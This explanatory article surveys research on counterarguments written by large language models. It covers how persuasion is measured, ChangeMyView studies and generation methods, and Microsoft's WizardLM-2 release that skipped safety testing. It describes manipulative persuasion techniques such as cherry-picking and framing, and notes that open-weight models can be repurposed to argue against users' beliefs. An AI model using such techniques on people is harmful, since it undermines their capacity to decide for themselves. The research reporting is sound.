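# Persuasive counterarguments written by large language models, and the risk of opinion manipulation

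## What is a counterargument, and how is a change of opinion measured?

A counterargument is a text that gives reasons against a stated opinion, or against the reasons someone has offered for it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write one in seconds on almost any subject and tailor it to what a particular reader has said. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys dozens of experiments on whether such texts change people's minds. Some of the researchers hope to use the models against false beliefs, for instance by having a model talk with people who believe in a conspiracy theory. Others fear that a government or a party could use them to shift public opinion on a large scale without anyone noticing. Judging either possibility requires measuring changes of opinion, which researchers do in several ways that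 are easy to confuse.

### Claims, premises and attacks on them

Suppose someone says to their family, "We should get a dog, because a dog would make us exercise." The claim is that the family should get a dog. The premise, or the reason given for the claim, is that a dog would make them exercise.

Alshomary, Syed and colleagues (2021), in *Argument Undermining*, follow the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton in separating three ways to attack such an argument. A rebuttal opposes the claim, for example by saying that we shouldn't have a dog because nobody is home during the day. An undermining attack denies the premise, for example by saying that a dog wouldn't make us exercise because we would be paying a dog walker within a month. An undercut grants the premise but denies that it supports the claim, for example by saying that a dog would make us exercise, but so would cycling to work,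 without an animal to feed.

Counterarguments in real disputes are harder to classify. In an example that Alshomary and colleagues take from the web, someone argues that feminism has brought America nothing but trouble, partly because countries such as Iraq need it more. A reply objects that worse treatment of women elsewhere does not make their treatment in America good. Alshomary and colleagues class this as undermining, but it could equally be called an undercut, since the reply doesn't dispute that women elsewhere are treated worse.

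Insults and bare contradictions don't count as counterarguments under this definition because they offer no reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* likewise focuses on argumentation as a public exchange of reasons. A counterargument doesn't have to be sound or convince anybody to meet the definition.

### What a large language model is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts well which word or fragment comes next. That writing includes a good deal of argument, in newspaper columns, court judgments and online forums, so a program that predicts it well can also continue an argument on either side.

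Next, the developers train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. If a user then asks for the case against rent control, the model writes one, whereas before this training it might have produced a list of similar requests. In a further stage, people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those. All training after the first stage of text prediction is called post-training.

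People do not always prefer what is true. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that training on human feedback can teach models to project false confidence and to agree with what the user already thinks. The tendency to agree makes a model a worse critic, but an instruction to argue the other side usually overrides it.

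### The standard experiment

In most experiments in this field, participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a treated group or a control group. The treated group reads a counterargument or discusses the statement with a model, while the control group reads nothing or chats with a model about something unrelated. Then everyone rates the statement again.

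Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, both in age and politics and in traits nobody measured, such as stubbornness. If large groups later differ, the message is therefore probably the cause. Careful teams also preregister the study by filing a dated plan before they collect data, which commits them to the outcome they will measure and the comparison they will make. Without such a plan, a team could try twenty comparisons and report only the most favorable one.

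Take an invented example. Two groups both start with an average agreement of 70 with the statement "Cities should ban cars from their centres". The treated group reads a counterargument and falls to 58. The control group reads nothing and falls to 68. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

(58 − 70) − (68 − 70) = −12 − (−2) = −10

The counterargument lowered agreement by 10 percentage points, where one point is one step on the scale. A researcher without a control group would have reported 12, because people's answers shift a little even when they read nothing. Someone who picks an extreme number the first time tends to pick a milder one the second, and being asked the question can start a person thinking about the issue. The control group lets the researcher subtract this shift, but it cannot remove every distortion, since participants who read the counterargument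 may report a change of mind just to please the people paying them.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD in the invented example is 25 points, the 10-point effect is 10/25, or 0.4 SD. On a scale from 1 to 7 with an SD of 1.5, an effect of 0.4 SD would be a shift of 0.6 points. The converted effect also depends on how divided the sample is. With an SD of 40, the same 10-point effect would be only 0.25 SD.

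An average also doesn't show whose opinions changed. A 10-point drop could mean that everyone's score fell by 10, or that one person in five fell by 50 and the rest didn't change. In the example, the average treated participant still favours the ban, with a score of 58.

The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which about 24% of people who had read no article agreed with a propaganda thesis, compared with 47% of those who had read a propaganda article by a human author. The difference of 23 percentage points in the share who agreed is the effect of reading an article compared with reading none.

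*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison. In nine studies at Google DeepMind, 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either talked with a model for at least five exchanges or turned over a set of information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. The difference between the groups therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information, so a model could change people's beliefs considerably and still show a small effect. Because participants can change a rating without consequence, Akbulut and colleagues also asked them to act on their final view, first by agreeing to do something in principle and then by committing money.

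### Odds ratios and ratings of quality

When the outcome is a yes or a no, researchers often report an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, in another invented trial, that 30 of 100 treated participants lower their agreement, and 20 of 100 in the control group do. The odds are 30/70 and 20/80, or about 0.43 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. A journalist might report this as "70% higher odds of changing your mind", but only ten more people in every hundred lowered their agreement, and the ratio doesn't show by how much. The effect can seem even larger when the outcome is rare. If two people in a thousand lower their agreement in the treated group and one in a thousand does in the control group, the odds ratio is about 2.

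Other studies ask readers how convincing a text is. This makes it practical to compare many texts, but a reader can rate an essay highly without changing their mind. Noels and colleagues therefore treat such ratings as proxies, and count only a change in belief, attitude, intention or behaviour as direct evidence of persuasion. In one study they describe, readers rated the arguments in pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as stronger than those in official messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those ratings don't show whether any reader became more willing to be vaccinated.

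Ratings also depend on factors outside the text. Noels and colleagues report experiments in which people rated the same content higher after learning that a human had written it. In another set of experiments, people gave higher ratings to messages tailored to their personality, but the messages had smaller and less consistent effects on how much they would pay or donate.

### ChangeMyView and its deltas

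Much of the evidence comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that Kal Turnbull founded in January 2013. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules, and many later researchers have reused its collection of threads. Posters must explain in at least 500 characters why they hold the view, and must answer their challengers promptly. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies to it with a delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change, and explains what changed and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a leaderboard. Any reader may award a delta, according to the forum's guidance as quoted by The Next Web (2019), but Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster.

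*Winning Arguments* also shows why the forum is useful to researchers. Several people try to change the same person's mind on the same question, and that person marks the attempt that worked. Under one post against fixed speed limits, for example, two commenters raised overlapping objections, but only one changed the poster's view. Now that models write so much of the web, the older threads are also useful because no language model can have written them. For this reason, *I understand your perspective* (2026) still uses the 2016 collection of 20,626 posts and roughly 1.26 million comments.

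A poster can award a delta without fully reversing their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reproduces a thread in which the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. After some discussion, a commenter asked why the country shouldn't raise pay for all teachers instead. The poster agreed that all of them should earn enough to make the job competitive, and gave a delta. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) distinguish three outcomes that are all marked by the same delta: full reversals of a view, modifications of it, and concessions, where the poster grants a good point but otherwise keeps the same view.

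Deltas are rare, but the measured rate depends on which replies are counted and how deltas are credited. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) found that roughly 1% of about 5.8 million replies to 100,170 posts had earned one. *Can AI Change Your View?* gives a figure closer to 3% for human commenters. It counts only direct replies to the post, which must challenge the post under the forum's rules, and credits each reply with any delta won further down its thread. A model's success rate on the forum therefore looks quite different depending on which baseline it is compared with.

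A delta rate also doesn't measure a persuasive effect the way an experiment would, because ordinary threads have no control group and the posters have chosen to have their views challenged. Freeborn and colleagues add that a delta is a yes-or-no signal from one person, which almost certainly misses smaller shifts in opinion, and that the forum attracts fluent English speakers who like good-faith debate. In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, even among newcomers to the forum, so some of what looks like skill in arguing may be speed. They drew no causal conclusions from their data.

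### Persuasion, manipulation and misinformation

A drop of 10 points could come from a sound argument, a trick or a lie. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to convince, does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

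A mechanism-based approach classifies messages by the persuasive devices they use, such as flattery, fearmongering or false authority, rather than by their outcomes. Outcomes vary too much from person to person to be the basis for classification. A model that persuades its users to count calories may help one and harm another who is already underweight. Rational persuasion can also cause harm, as when a parent follows good advice about a nutritious meal and the child has an allergy nobody knows about.

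Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them knows it. Noels and colleagues note that some writers use "misinformation" only for honest errors and call deliberate falsehoods "disinformation".

An argument can be manipulative even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a model is instructed to talk a patient out of an operation. It correctly states that 10 in every 100 patients die within five years of the surgery, dwells on those deaths, and leaves out that 30 in every 100 die without it. The patient is then worse placed to decide than before. El-Sayed and colleagues list both techniques used here, cherry-picking and framing. Framing matters because people judge a treatment differently by its mortality rate than by its survival rate, even when the underlying figures are identical.

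A person can spread misinformation without manipulating anyone. Suppose a father argues against sweets at a birthday party because he believes sugar makes children hyperactive. Controlled trials have not supported this, but he is sincere, he gives his reason openly, and anyone at the party can dispute it.

This distinction is hard to apply to language models, because it is hard to say what sincerity would mean in a program. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a division of false statements into those the speaker believes, those meant to mislead, and those made with no particular aim. Among people, only the second kind counts as deception. If a model invents a statistic without being instructed to deceive, the result seems closest to the third kind. But El-Sayed and colleagues' own definition of manipulative output doesn't mention intent, so the statistic could still qualify if it misrepresents the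 facts and impairs the reader's judgment. Two years later, Akbulut and colleagues write of *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason, which is a narrower test and a harder one to apply to a machine.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session, and an opinion scale measures only their combined effect. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", whatever mix of reasons and manipulation produced the change, and count the model's manipulative moves separately. They found that more frequent manipulation did not consistently predict larger changes.

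## How does a language model write a counterargument?

Anyone who argues against an opinion has to choose which part of it to attack. Methods for getting a language model to write a counterargument differ mainly in how they make that choice. Some programs pick a target in a separate step before writing. A modern model that is simply asked for a counterargument settles on a target as it writes.

### Three attacks on one opinion

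*LLM DEBATE OPPONENT* (Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) includes the short opinion that schools should abolish homework because it infringes on free time. Each of Walton's three attacks gives a different reply. A rebuttal might be that schools should keep homework because children soon forget a method they practised only once in class, which leaves the point about free time unanswered. A reply that undermines the premise could be that twenty minutes of homework leaves a child the rest of the evening. An undercut would be that homework does take up free time, but so do piano lessons and washing up, and nobody wants to abolish those.

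The opinion also depends on an unstated premise, which Ozaki and colleagues express as the idea that free time is inherently more productive. A reply could attack this premise directly: "Children spend much of their free time watching videos, and an hour of videos isn't worth more than an hour of fractions." This reply could count as undermining or as an undercut, because the premise it denies links the loss of free time to the conclusion. Ozaki and colleagues rate such attacks highly because the whole opinion depends on the premise and the opinion's author hasn't defended it. A program that uses only the stated text will miss this premise.

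### Retrieval, planning and one-sentence rebuttals

Early programs needed a lot of help to produce any of these replies. In 2018 Xinyu Hua and Lu Wang built a system for answering ChangeMyView posts. It retrieved passages from Wikipedia, planned the key points of the reply and then wrote it. Given the opinion on homework, such a system might retrieve a paragraph about homework and exam results, pick "practice" and "grades" as key points, and write a few sentences around them.

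Its successors searched more sources. According to *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri, 2025), Hua and other colleagues added news outlets in 2019, and another team indexed Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. These systems could use only documents collected beforehand, so they had no information about later events.

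IBM's Project Debater divided the work further, using separate components to find and index arguments, match them to the topic, rebut the opponent and assemble the speech (Alshomary, 2023, *Audience-Aware Argument Generation*). The system debated a human expert in front of a live audience.

Alshomary's own programs infer the main point of the opponent's text, which people often leave unstated, and look for its weak premises, then use both to write the reply. The resulting counterarguments were more effective than those written without this analysis. But Ozaki and colleagues point out that the version Alshomary and colleagues published in 2021 could attack only premises that the opponent had spelled out. It therefore could not have attacked the hidden premise about free time.

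In *Argue with Me Tersely*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2023) set a narrower task, answering one sentence with one sentence. Over 42 days, 24 annotators with debating experience picked out the sentences in ChangeMyView replies that countered a quoted statement. The resulting dataset, ArgTersely, contains 31,197 pairs of arguments and counterarguments.

Lin and colleagues also built a system for the task from LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, in a small version with 7 billion internal numbers, or parameters. It works in three steps:

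1. Several prompts each direct the model to look for one kind of error in the original sentence, such as a factual mistake, a logical fallacy or a selective reading of the evidence.
2. The model writes a candidate reply for each prompt.
3. A second, smaller model, trained on the annotators' choices, selects the best candidate.

Human judges ranked the system's reply first in 62% of cases. They ranked Alpaca-LoRA, the same LLaMA model with general training in following instructions, first in 27%, and LLaMA without that training first in 10%. Lin and colleagues noticed that models without instruction training, including the much larger GPT-3, tended to extend the original argument instead of opposing it, as one would expect of models trained only to predict text.

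The error prompts and the final selection both improved the counterarguments. Quality fell when Lin and colleagues replaced the prompts with simple requests such as "Give me the counterargument", and also when they picked a candidate at random. But their model was small even for 2023, and a larger one may need less guidance.

### A single instruction

A modern model can write a counterargument from a one-sentence instruction. For *I understand your perspective*, Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska took ChangeMyView posts, added the words "You have one chance to change my view", and kept the first answer, up to 600 tokens (word fragments). They gave the models no evidence, no list of premises and no advice on how to argue.

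The model writes its reply one word fragment at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next fragment from the post, the instruction and what it has written so far. Suppose the most likely words after "Schools should keep homework because" are "practice" at 40%, "children" at 25% and "parents" at 10%. Dönmez and Falenska used a setting that limits the choice to the most likely options that together reach 60%, so the model would choose between "practice" and "children", and never write "parents". Each word it picks affects the rest of the reply, so running the model twice on the same post can produce arguments against different parts of the opinion.

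This method requires few resources but gives little control over the result. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models without a length limit tend to write long, essay-like answers that overdo the persuasion, offer little evidence and fit poorly with the original argument. They therefore limited replies to three sentences. On philosophical or very personal topics, the models often gave bland, safe answers, which the researchers attributed to safety training.

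### Does it help to find the hidden premise first?

Ozaki and colleagues wanted to build a program that students could debate against. Their first version, built on GPT-3.5, lost to middle-school pupils trained in English competitive debate, and experts from the Japan Parliamentary Debate Association told them that model-written counterarguments were often weak. So they tried to make models follow the procedure of good debaters, who don't usually start with the first objection that comes to mind.

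In the full procedure, the model first lists the premises behind the opinion, including unstated ones. It then picks one to attack, using criteria for a critical premise that the researchers developed with debate experts. Finally, it writes a counterargument against that premise. A simpler version considers only stated premises, and the simplest also omits the criteria.

Ozaki and colleagues ran each version in two ways. In the multi-step form, each stage had its own prompt, and the output of one stage went into the next. In the one-step form, a single prompt contained all the instructions. Their seventh method was a plain request for a counterargument. Three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote counterarguments on 100 topics from the debate site idebate, and GPT-4o compared the results. These are the shares of direct comparisons that the one-step form won:

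| Version of the procedure | Attacks a more critical premise | Attacks a more implicit premise | Stronger overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and unstated premises, with criteria | 61% | 73% | 65% |
| Stated premises only, with criteria | 68% | 75% | 56% |
| Stated premises only, without criteria | 68% | 78% | 49% |

The single-prompt form did better than the multi-step form in every comparison except overall strength for the simplest version, where the two were about equal. The plain request also did better than every multi-step version. It ranked near the top for overall strength in 76% of cases, compared with 73% for the fullest multi-step procedure and 16% for the simplest. But when the fullest procedure was given as a single prompt, it ranked near the top in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for the plain request. Telling a model to look for hidden premises therefore seems to help, as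 long as it doesn't have to produce a finished list of them before it starts writing.

Ozaki and colleagues suggest several reasons. In training, a model learns to associate claims with the usual replies to them, and a direct request can draw on that association. When a prompt asks only for a list of premises, the list can omit the point of the debate. Errors carry over from one stage to the next. If the first stage wrongly includes the premise that teachers set homework as a punishment, the last stage will produce a fluent rebuttal of a claim that was not in the original argument.

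Choosing which premise to attack is also hard. In an earlier test by Ozaki and colleagues, experts agreed with 79% of the premises GPT-4 marked as good targets, so about one attack in five would have started from a poor choice. The figure for Claude 2.1 was 51%, lower than the 62% a program could have reached by always giving the most common answer. The experts also sometimes disagreed with each other about the best target.

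These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. It also relied heavily on GPT-4o to judge texts it had partly written. Debate experts evaluated a sample of 40, and their rankings agreed only modestly with one another, at 0.30 to 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o agreed with the experts slightly less, at about 0.25. A difference as large as 73% to 27% is probably real despite this much noise, but a difference of 56% to 44% may not be.

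*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) provides a second, rougher check. It tested eleven models on ten tasks that involved writing arguments or parts of arguments, and scored the output by its similarity in meaning to a reference text, though a good counterargument can differ a great deal from the reference. Telling the models to "think step by step" lowered the score for nine of the eleven. The two exceptions were versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Including four worked examples in the prompt raised the score for nine of the eleven. All these changes were small, at most 0.03 when most scores were above 0.8.

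More elaborate planning may still help. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that estimates how strongly an audience will resist a message, then assigns each subtopic an appeal to reason, to emotion or to the speaker's credibility. The system outperformed its rivals on three collections of arguments, including one from ChangeMyView. In a further test, its arguments often shifted the stance of judges playing resistant opponents. Judges playing a role are a weak substitute for real sceptics, so this test provides little evidence about whether real readers would change their minds. These results don't contradict those of Ozaki and colleagues, because planning a whole argument is different from searching separately for one premise.

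The choice of target affects how much a counterargument changes real readers' attitudes. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), researchers used language models to ask people about a strongly held attitude and the belief they considered central to it. Each participant then received a factual counterargument to that belief, a factual counterargument to another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo. Both kinds of counterargument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect was still there a week later. But the attitude changed more, and for longer, when the counterargument addressed the central belief.

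This design also lets the model ask people which premise their opinion depends on, so it doesn't have to rely on the inference that Ozaki and colleagues found unreliable. In the homework case, it might learn that the parent cares little about productivity and mostly wants a quiet evening without fights over homework. Even a clever argument that free time is unproductive would then not address the parent's main reason.

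### Evidence from the web

A model that writes from memory can invent a statistic or use an outdated one. To reduce this risk, Yeginbergen and colleagues had a program search the web before the model wrote its reply. The program first produces five search queries to challenge the main points of the original argument. For the opinion on homework, one query might be about how much time children of different ages spend on it, and another about whether pupils with less homework do worse at school. The program runs the queries through a search engine and gives the model the results along with the original argument. The results averaged about 5,500 words, and the reply could be at most three sentences long.

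Yeginbergen and colleagues first tried fixed collections such as Wikipedia, but these often lacked information on the argument's specific subject. They then tested web search with two models, Command R+ (104 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B (7 billion). Each model wrote counterarguments with and without the search results. Human evaluators rated a sample of 75 on five qualities, using a scale from 1 to 3, and three other language models also scored the counterarguments. Search improved the counterarguments, particularly their relevance to the original argument, apparent persuasiveness and factual accuracy.

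The test favoured search, however, because Yeginbergen and colleagues built it from 150 arguments and kept only those to which facts could add something useful. Search results may not matter to someone who thinks homework intrudes on family life, whatever it does for grades. Searching also doesn't guarantee a balanced reply. Queries that challenge an argument tend to return evidence against it, so a reply can cite real sources and still leave out most of what is known.

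### How people rated the results

Ajjour and colleagues also asked people to rate counterarguments, because they considered their automatic score unreliable for this kind of writing. They used a task that Hua and Wang designed in 2018, in which a program receives a ChangeMyView argument with supporting information from Wikipedia and writes a reply. They tested two versions of each of four open-weight models. One version was further trained on examples of this task, and the other on the benchmark's other tasks, such as spotting fallacies or finding premises. Each version answered 50 arguments, and three annotators rated all 400 replies from 1 to 5.

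Mistral-22b, after training on the task, scored best, averaging 3.49 for argumentativeness, 3.49 for countering the original argument and 2.67 for relevance. Alibaba's Qwen3-32b scored 3.23, 3.19 and 2.65 on the same measures. Mistral-7b scored nearly as well as Qwen3-32b with less than a quarter as many parameters, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE scored about 2 to 2.5 on all three. None of the models reached 3 for relevance, the middle of the scale, even with evidence in the prompt.

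Training the models only on other tasks lowered nearly all their ratings. Mistral-22b fell to 2.68 for argumentativeness and 2.81 for countering. After this training, all four models scored higher for countering than for argumentativeness, so they were slightly better at taking the opposite side than at giving good reasons for it.

These numbers come from models that Ajjour and colleagues had trained on forum replies or on unrelated exercises. A plain instruction to the original models might have produced better or worse counterarguments. The annotators didn't rate GPT-4.1, which had the highest average on the automatic tests. They also didn't rate any replies by human writers, so the ratings can't show whether a person would have done better.

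The annotators' ratings show how little the automatic score captures. The trained versions of Mistral-22b and Phi-3.5-MoE had similar automatic scores, 0.825 and 0.791, but the annotators rated them more than one point apart on a five-point scale for both argumentativeness and countering.

### WizardLM-2, an open-weight model

Nearly all these methods work with a model that anyone can download and run. One example is WizardLM-2. Its developers withdrew it within hours of publishing it, but they could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

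The WizardLM team at Microsoft announced the model on 15 April 2024 in *Introducing WizardLM-2!*. It came in three sizes. The smallest had 7 billion parameters and the middle one 70 billion. The largest, 8x22B, was a further-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral is a "mixture of experts": many of its layers contain eight alternative sets of parameters, and it uses only some of them for each word fragment. The team released the files for the smallest and largest versions and promised the 70B version within days.

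The training relied heavily on text that other models had written. On WizardLM's release page, the team wrote that human-written data was running out, and that data created by AI, with AI supervising the training step by step, would be the only path to more powerful models. One of the team's main techniques was Evol-Instruct, which Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) had introduced with an earlier model in *WizardLM*. A language model takes a set of simple instructions and rewrites them step by step into harder ones. "Argue against abolishing homework" might become "Argue against abolishing homework in primary schools, for a parent who works in the evenings, without mentioning exam results". A model trained on many such instructions practises meeting several conditions at once, which it also has to do when it writes a tailored counterargument.

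The team combined this with reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that makes highly rated answers more likely. Its version, RLEIF, supervised both the instructions and how the model reached its answers.

People compared answers from WizardLM-2 and other models on writing, coding, mathematics, reasoning and other tasks without knowing which model wrote which. According to the team, the largest version came very close to GPT-4-1106-preview, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, and did much better than other open-weight models.

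A user could have WizardLM-2 write a counterargument by pasting in an opinion and asking for the case against it. Its developers told users to begin each conversation with a fixed description of a curious user and an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Anyone who runs their own copy can replace that description with an instruction to argue against whatever the user believes, and can also retrain the model to be more persuasive.

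Microsoft soon took the model down. The company's Deployment Safety Board must approve models before publication, and it tests, among other things, whether they can produce violent or disturbing content, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the WizardLM team at Microsoft Research Asia explained that it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing because it hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new release process well.

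By then the model could not be completely withdrawn. Several people had already downloaded it, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, and copies were soon back online. The team had also released the 7B and 8x22B versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The missed test was for toxic content, so a model that passed it might still have been very good at changing people's minds.

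No published study appears to have asked WizardLM-2 to write counterarguments or measured their effect on readers' beliefs. The model's results on general tests don't show how persuasive it is, and neither do persuasion experiments with other models, which differ in size, training and instructions.

Newer open-weight models have overtaken WizardLM-2. In *ArgBench*, Llama-3.3-70b averaged 0.587 across all five groups of argument tasks and Qwen3-32b averaged 0.570, compared with 0.633 for GPT-4.1. Interest in hosting WizardLM-2 has also faded. OpenRouter connects users to models hosted by many companies, and its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives 18 November 2026 as the last date any provider offered the model. People who kept the files can still run it on their own machines.

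## Are the counterarguments sound, or do they only read well?

An argument is sound if its reasons are true and support its conclusion. "Schools should keep homework, because pupils who do an hour a night earn 20% more as adults" reads well, but the figure is made up. Even if it were true, pupils who do their homework might earn more for other reasons. A reader in a hurry may notice neither problem, so readers' approval is weak evidence that a counterargument is sound.

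### Evidence and style

Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2025), in *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric*, built Counterfire, a collection of 38,000 counterarguments to ChangeMyView posts, to see how well models combine evidence with style. For each of 2,000 posts, they retrieved relevant passages from a database of 12 million articles, including Wikipedia and major newspapers. They then gave a model a post, its passages and one of three instructions. The plain instruction was to use the evidence and be convincing. The "justification" instruction was to include facts, common ground and references, and the "reciprocity" instruction was to ask questions that would draw out the poster's opinions.

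One post proposed that parents who refuse to vaccinate their children should have to sign a form accepting responsibility if the child dies. GPT-3.5's plain reply opened with the point that the cause of a child's illness is often hard to establish, so blaming the parents might be unfair. The reciprocity reply opened with the question of how the contract would work if a child had a rare reaction to the vaccine. The justification reply opened with the objection that compulsory vaccination violates personal freedom. This opening is the most forceful of the three but the least relevant, because the post didn't propose compulsory vaccination. None of the openings used the retrieved evidence. That evidence included the fear that unvaccinated children put others at risk, so if anything it supported the poster.

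Verma and colleagues had eight crowdworkers rate each of 2,400 counterarguments. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the justification replies still scored higher on content and logic than the reciprocity replies. Plain replies also tended to score higher than reciprocity replies among the older models, but with GPT-4o the reciprocity replies scored higher than the plain ones.

GPT-3.5 seemed to use less of the evidence when asked for a particular style. On a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1, its plain replies scored 0.33, and its replies in each of the other two styles scored 0.17. Verma and colleagues call this a trade-off between evidence and style. But a faithful paraphrase would also score low, and a reply that copied a passage and drew the wrong conclusion from it would score high.

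Verma and colleagues then collected 10,000 rankings comparing GPT-3.5's replies with those of the forum's human users, with lower numbers for preferred replies. The human replies averaged 2.19 in the justification style and 2.24 in the reciprocity style, compared with 2.56 and 2.93 for GPT-3.5. The human replies contained fewer, more specific claims and were less polite. They chose GPT-3.5 for this test because it had the best quality ratings, ahead of even GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show how newer models would have compared with people.

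Some models had trouble arguing against the poster's opinion. Google's PaLM-2 supported that opinion in about 10% of cases. Llama 3.1 and Claude Haiku sometimes refused on ethical grounds, and Claude's tendency towards neutrality made its replies less forceful.

### "I understand your perspective"

In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska used the same model and forum but got the opposite result. They showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a counterargument by GPT-3.5 and a human comment that had earned a delta, and asked which reply was more likely to change the poster's view. Three people judged each pair of replies, and the majority chose the model's reply in 83% of cases.

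Those crowdworkers were bystanders judging replies to other people's posts. Every human comment in the test had changed the poster's view, by the poster's own account, but no poster saw the model's reply. The 83% therefore measures which replies the crowdworkers expected to work. Their own opinions probably affected their choices too. In 42 cases they agreed with only one of the two replies, and in 37 of those they also picked it as the more persuasive.

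Several differences between the studies could explain why people won in one and GPT-3.5 in the other. Counterfire required the model to work in retrieved passages, some of them unhelpful, and usually to follow a given style, while Dönmez and Falenska let it answer freely. Counterfire's raters ranked replies by their own preference, while Dönmez and Falenska's raters predicted somebody else's reaction. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so neither result is a good basis for a general claim that models argue better or worse than people.

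Dönmez and Falenska also looked for what might make the model's replies appealing. They used classifiers from earlier research to check for nine social signals in 13,504 social and political posts, the human comments on them and the model replies. For each signal, they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the signal in two groups of texts.

The odds of conveying knowledge were 1.84 times as high for human comments that earned a delta as for those that didn't. Dönmez and Falenska describe this as "84% more likely", but 84% is the increase in odds, not probability. If 20% of the unsuccessful comments conveyed knowledge, their odds would be 0.25, and the odds for successful comments would be 0.25 × 1.84 = 0.46, or a share of about 32%. The odds ratio for similarity was 1.58, and comments with none of the nine signals had 40% lower odds of success.

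The next table compares the model replies with the human comments that earned deltas. A ratio above 1 means the signal was more common in the model replies.

| Signal | What it conveys | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to rely on the other person's judgement | Far above 1 |
| Support | Emotional or practical help | 6.5 |
| Status | Appreciation, gratitude or admiration | 2.6 |
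| Power | Control over what others do | 2.2 |
| Conflict | Contrasting or diverging views | 2.0 |
| Identity | Belonging to the same group | 1.7 |
| Fun | Leisure, laughter or joy | 1.7 |
| Similarity | Shared interests, motives or outlook | 0.6 |
| Knowledge | Ideas or information | 0.5 |

Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often by opening with the sentence that gave the paper its title. Trust was the second rarest signal in the successful human comments. The models also relied less on knowledge and similarity, the two signals most closely associated with success among people.

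Dönmez and Falenska also argue that, like successful commenters, the models mirror the poster's signals, for instance by answering support with support. GPT-3.5 mirrored support, knowledge and similarity more than those commenters did, while Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on average mirrored them less. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

*AI Argues Differently* (2025) reports that three models replied to ChangeMyView posts in a similar way. Compared with human replies, theirs were closer to textbook arguments, more openly respectful and more positive, and they used a less varied vocabulary. They also matched the style of the original post more closely. These differences were consistent enough for a simple program to identify the model-written comments very reliably.

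### Which human replies earn deltas?

Freeborn and colleagues examined a question related to whether politeness is enough to persuade posters, using human replies from 3,051 ChangeMyView discussions. A language model labelled which of ten strategies each reply used, and a statistical model estimated how each strategy related to the chance of a delta. Conceding a point had the strongest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by empathy (+0.39). Logic and evidence had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.16), challenging the poster's assumptions had a more negative one (−0.37), and changing the subject had the lowest (−0.48). Because the statistical model also weights each strategy by a forecast of whether the poster will give way, these coefficients show direction and relative strength but don't convert into a fixed change in the odds.

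Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession establishes common ground, so the other person considers the evidence that follows more fairly. A direct attack may touch the background beliefs on which the two people differ most. That is plausible, but the data would look much the same if people conceded points when a discussion was already going well and cited statistics when it wasn't. The labels are also rough, and Freeborn and colleagues warn that "logical reasoning and evidence" may include replies that mention evidence without using it well.

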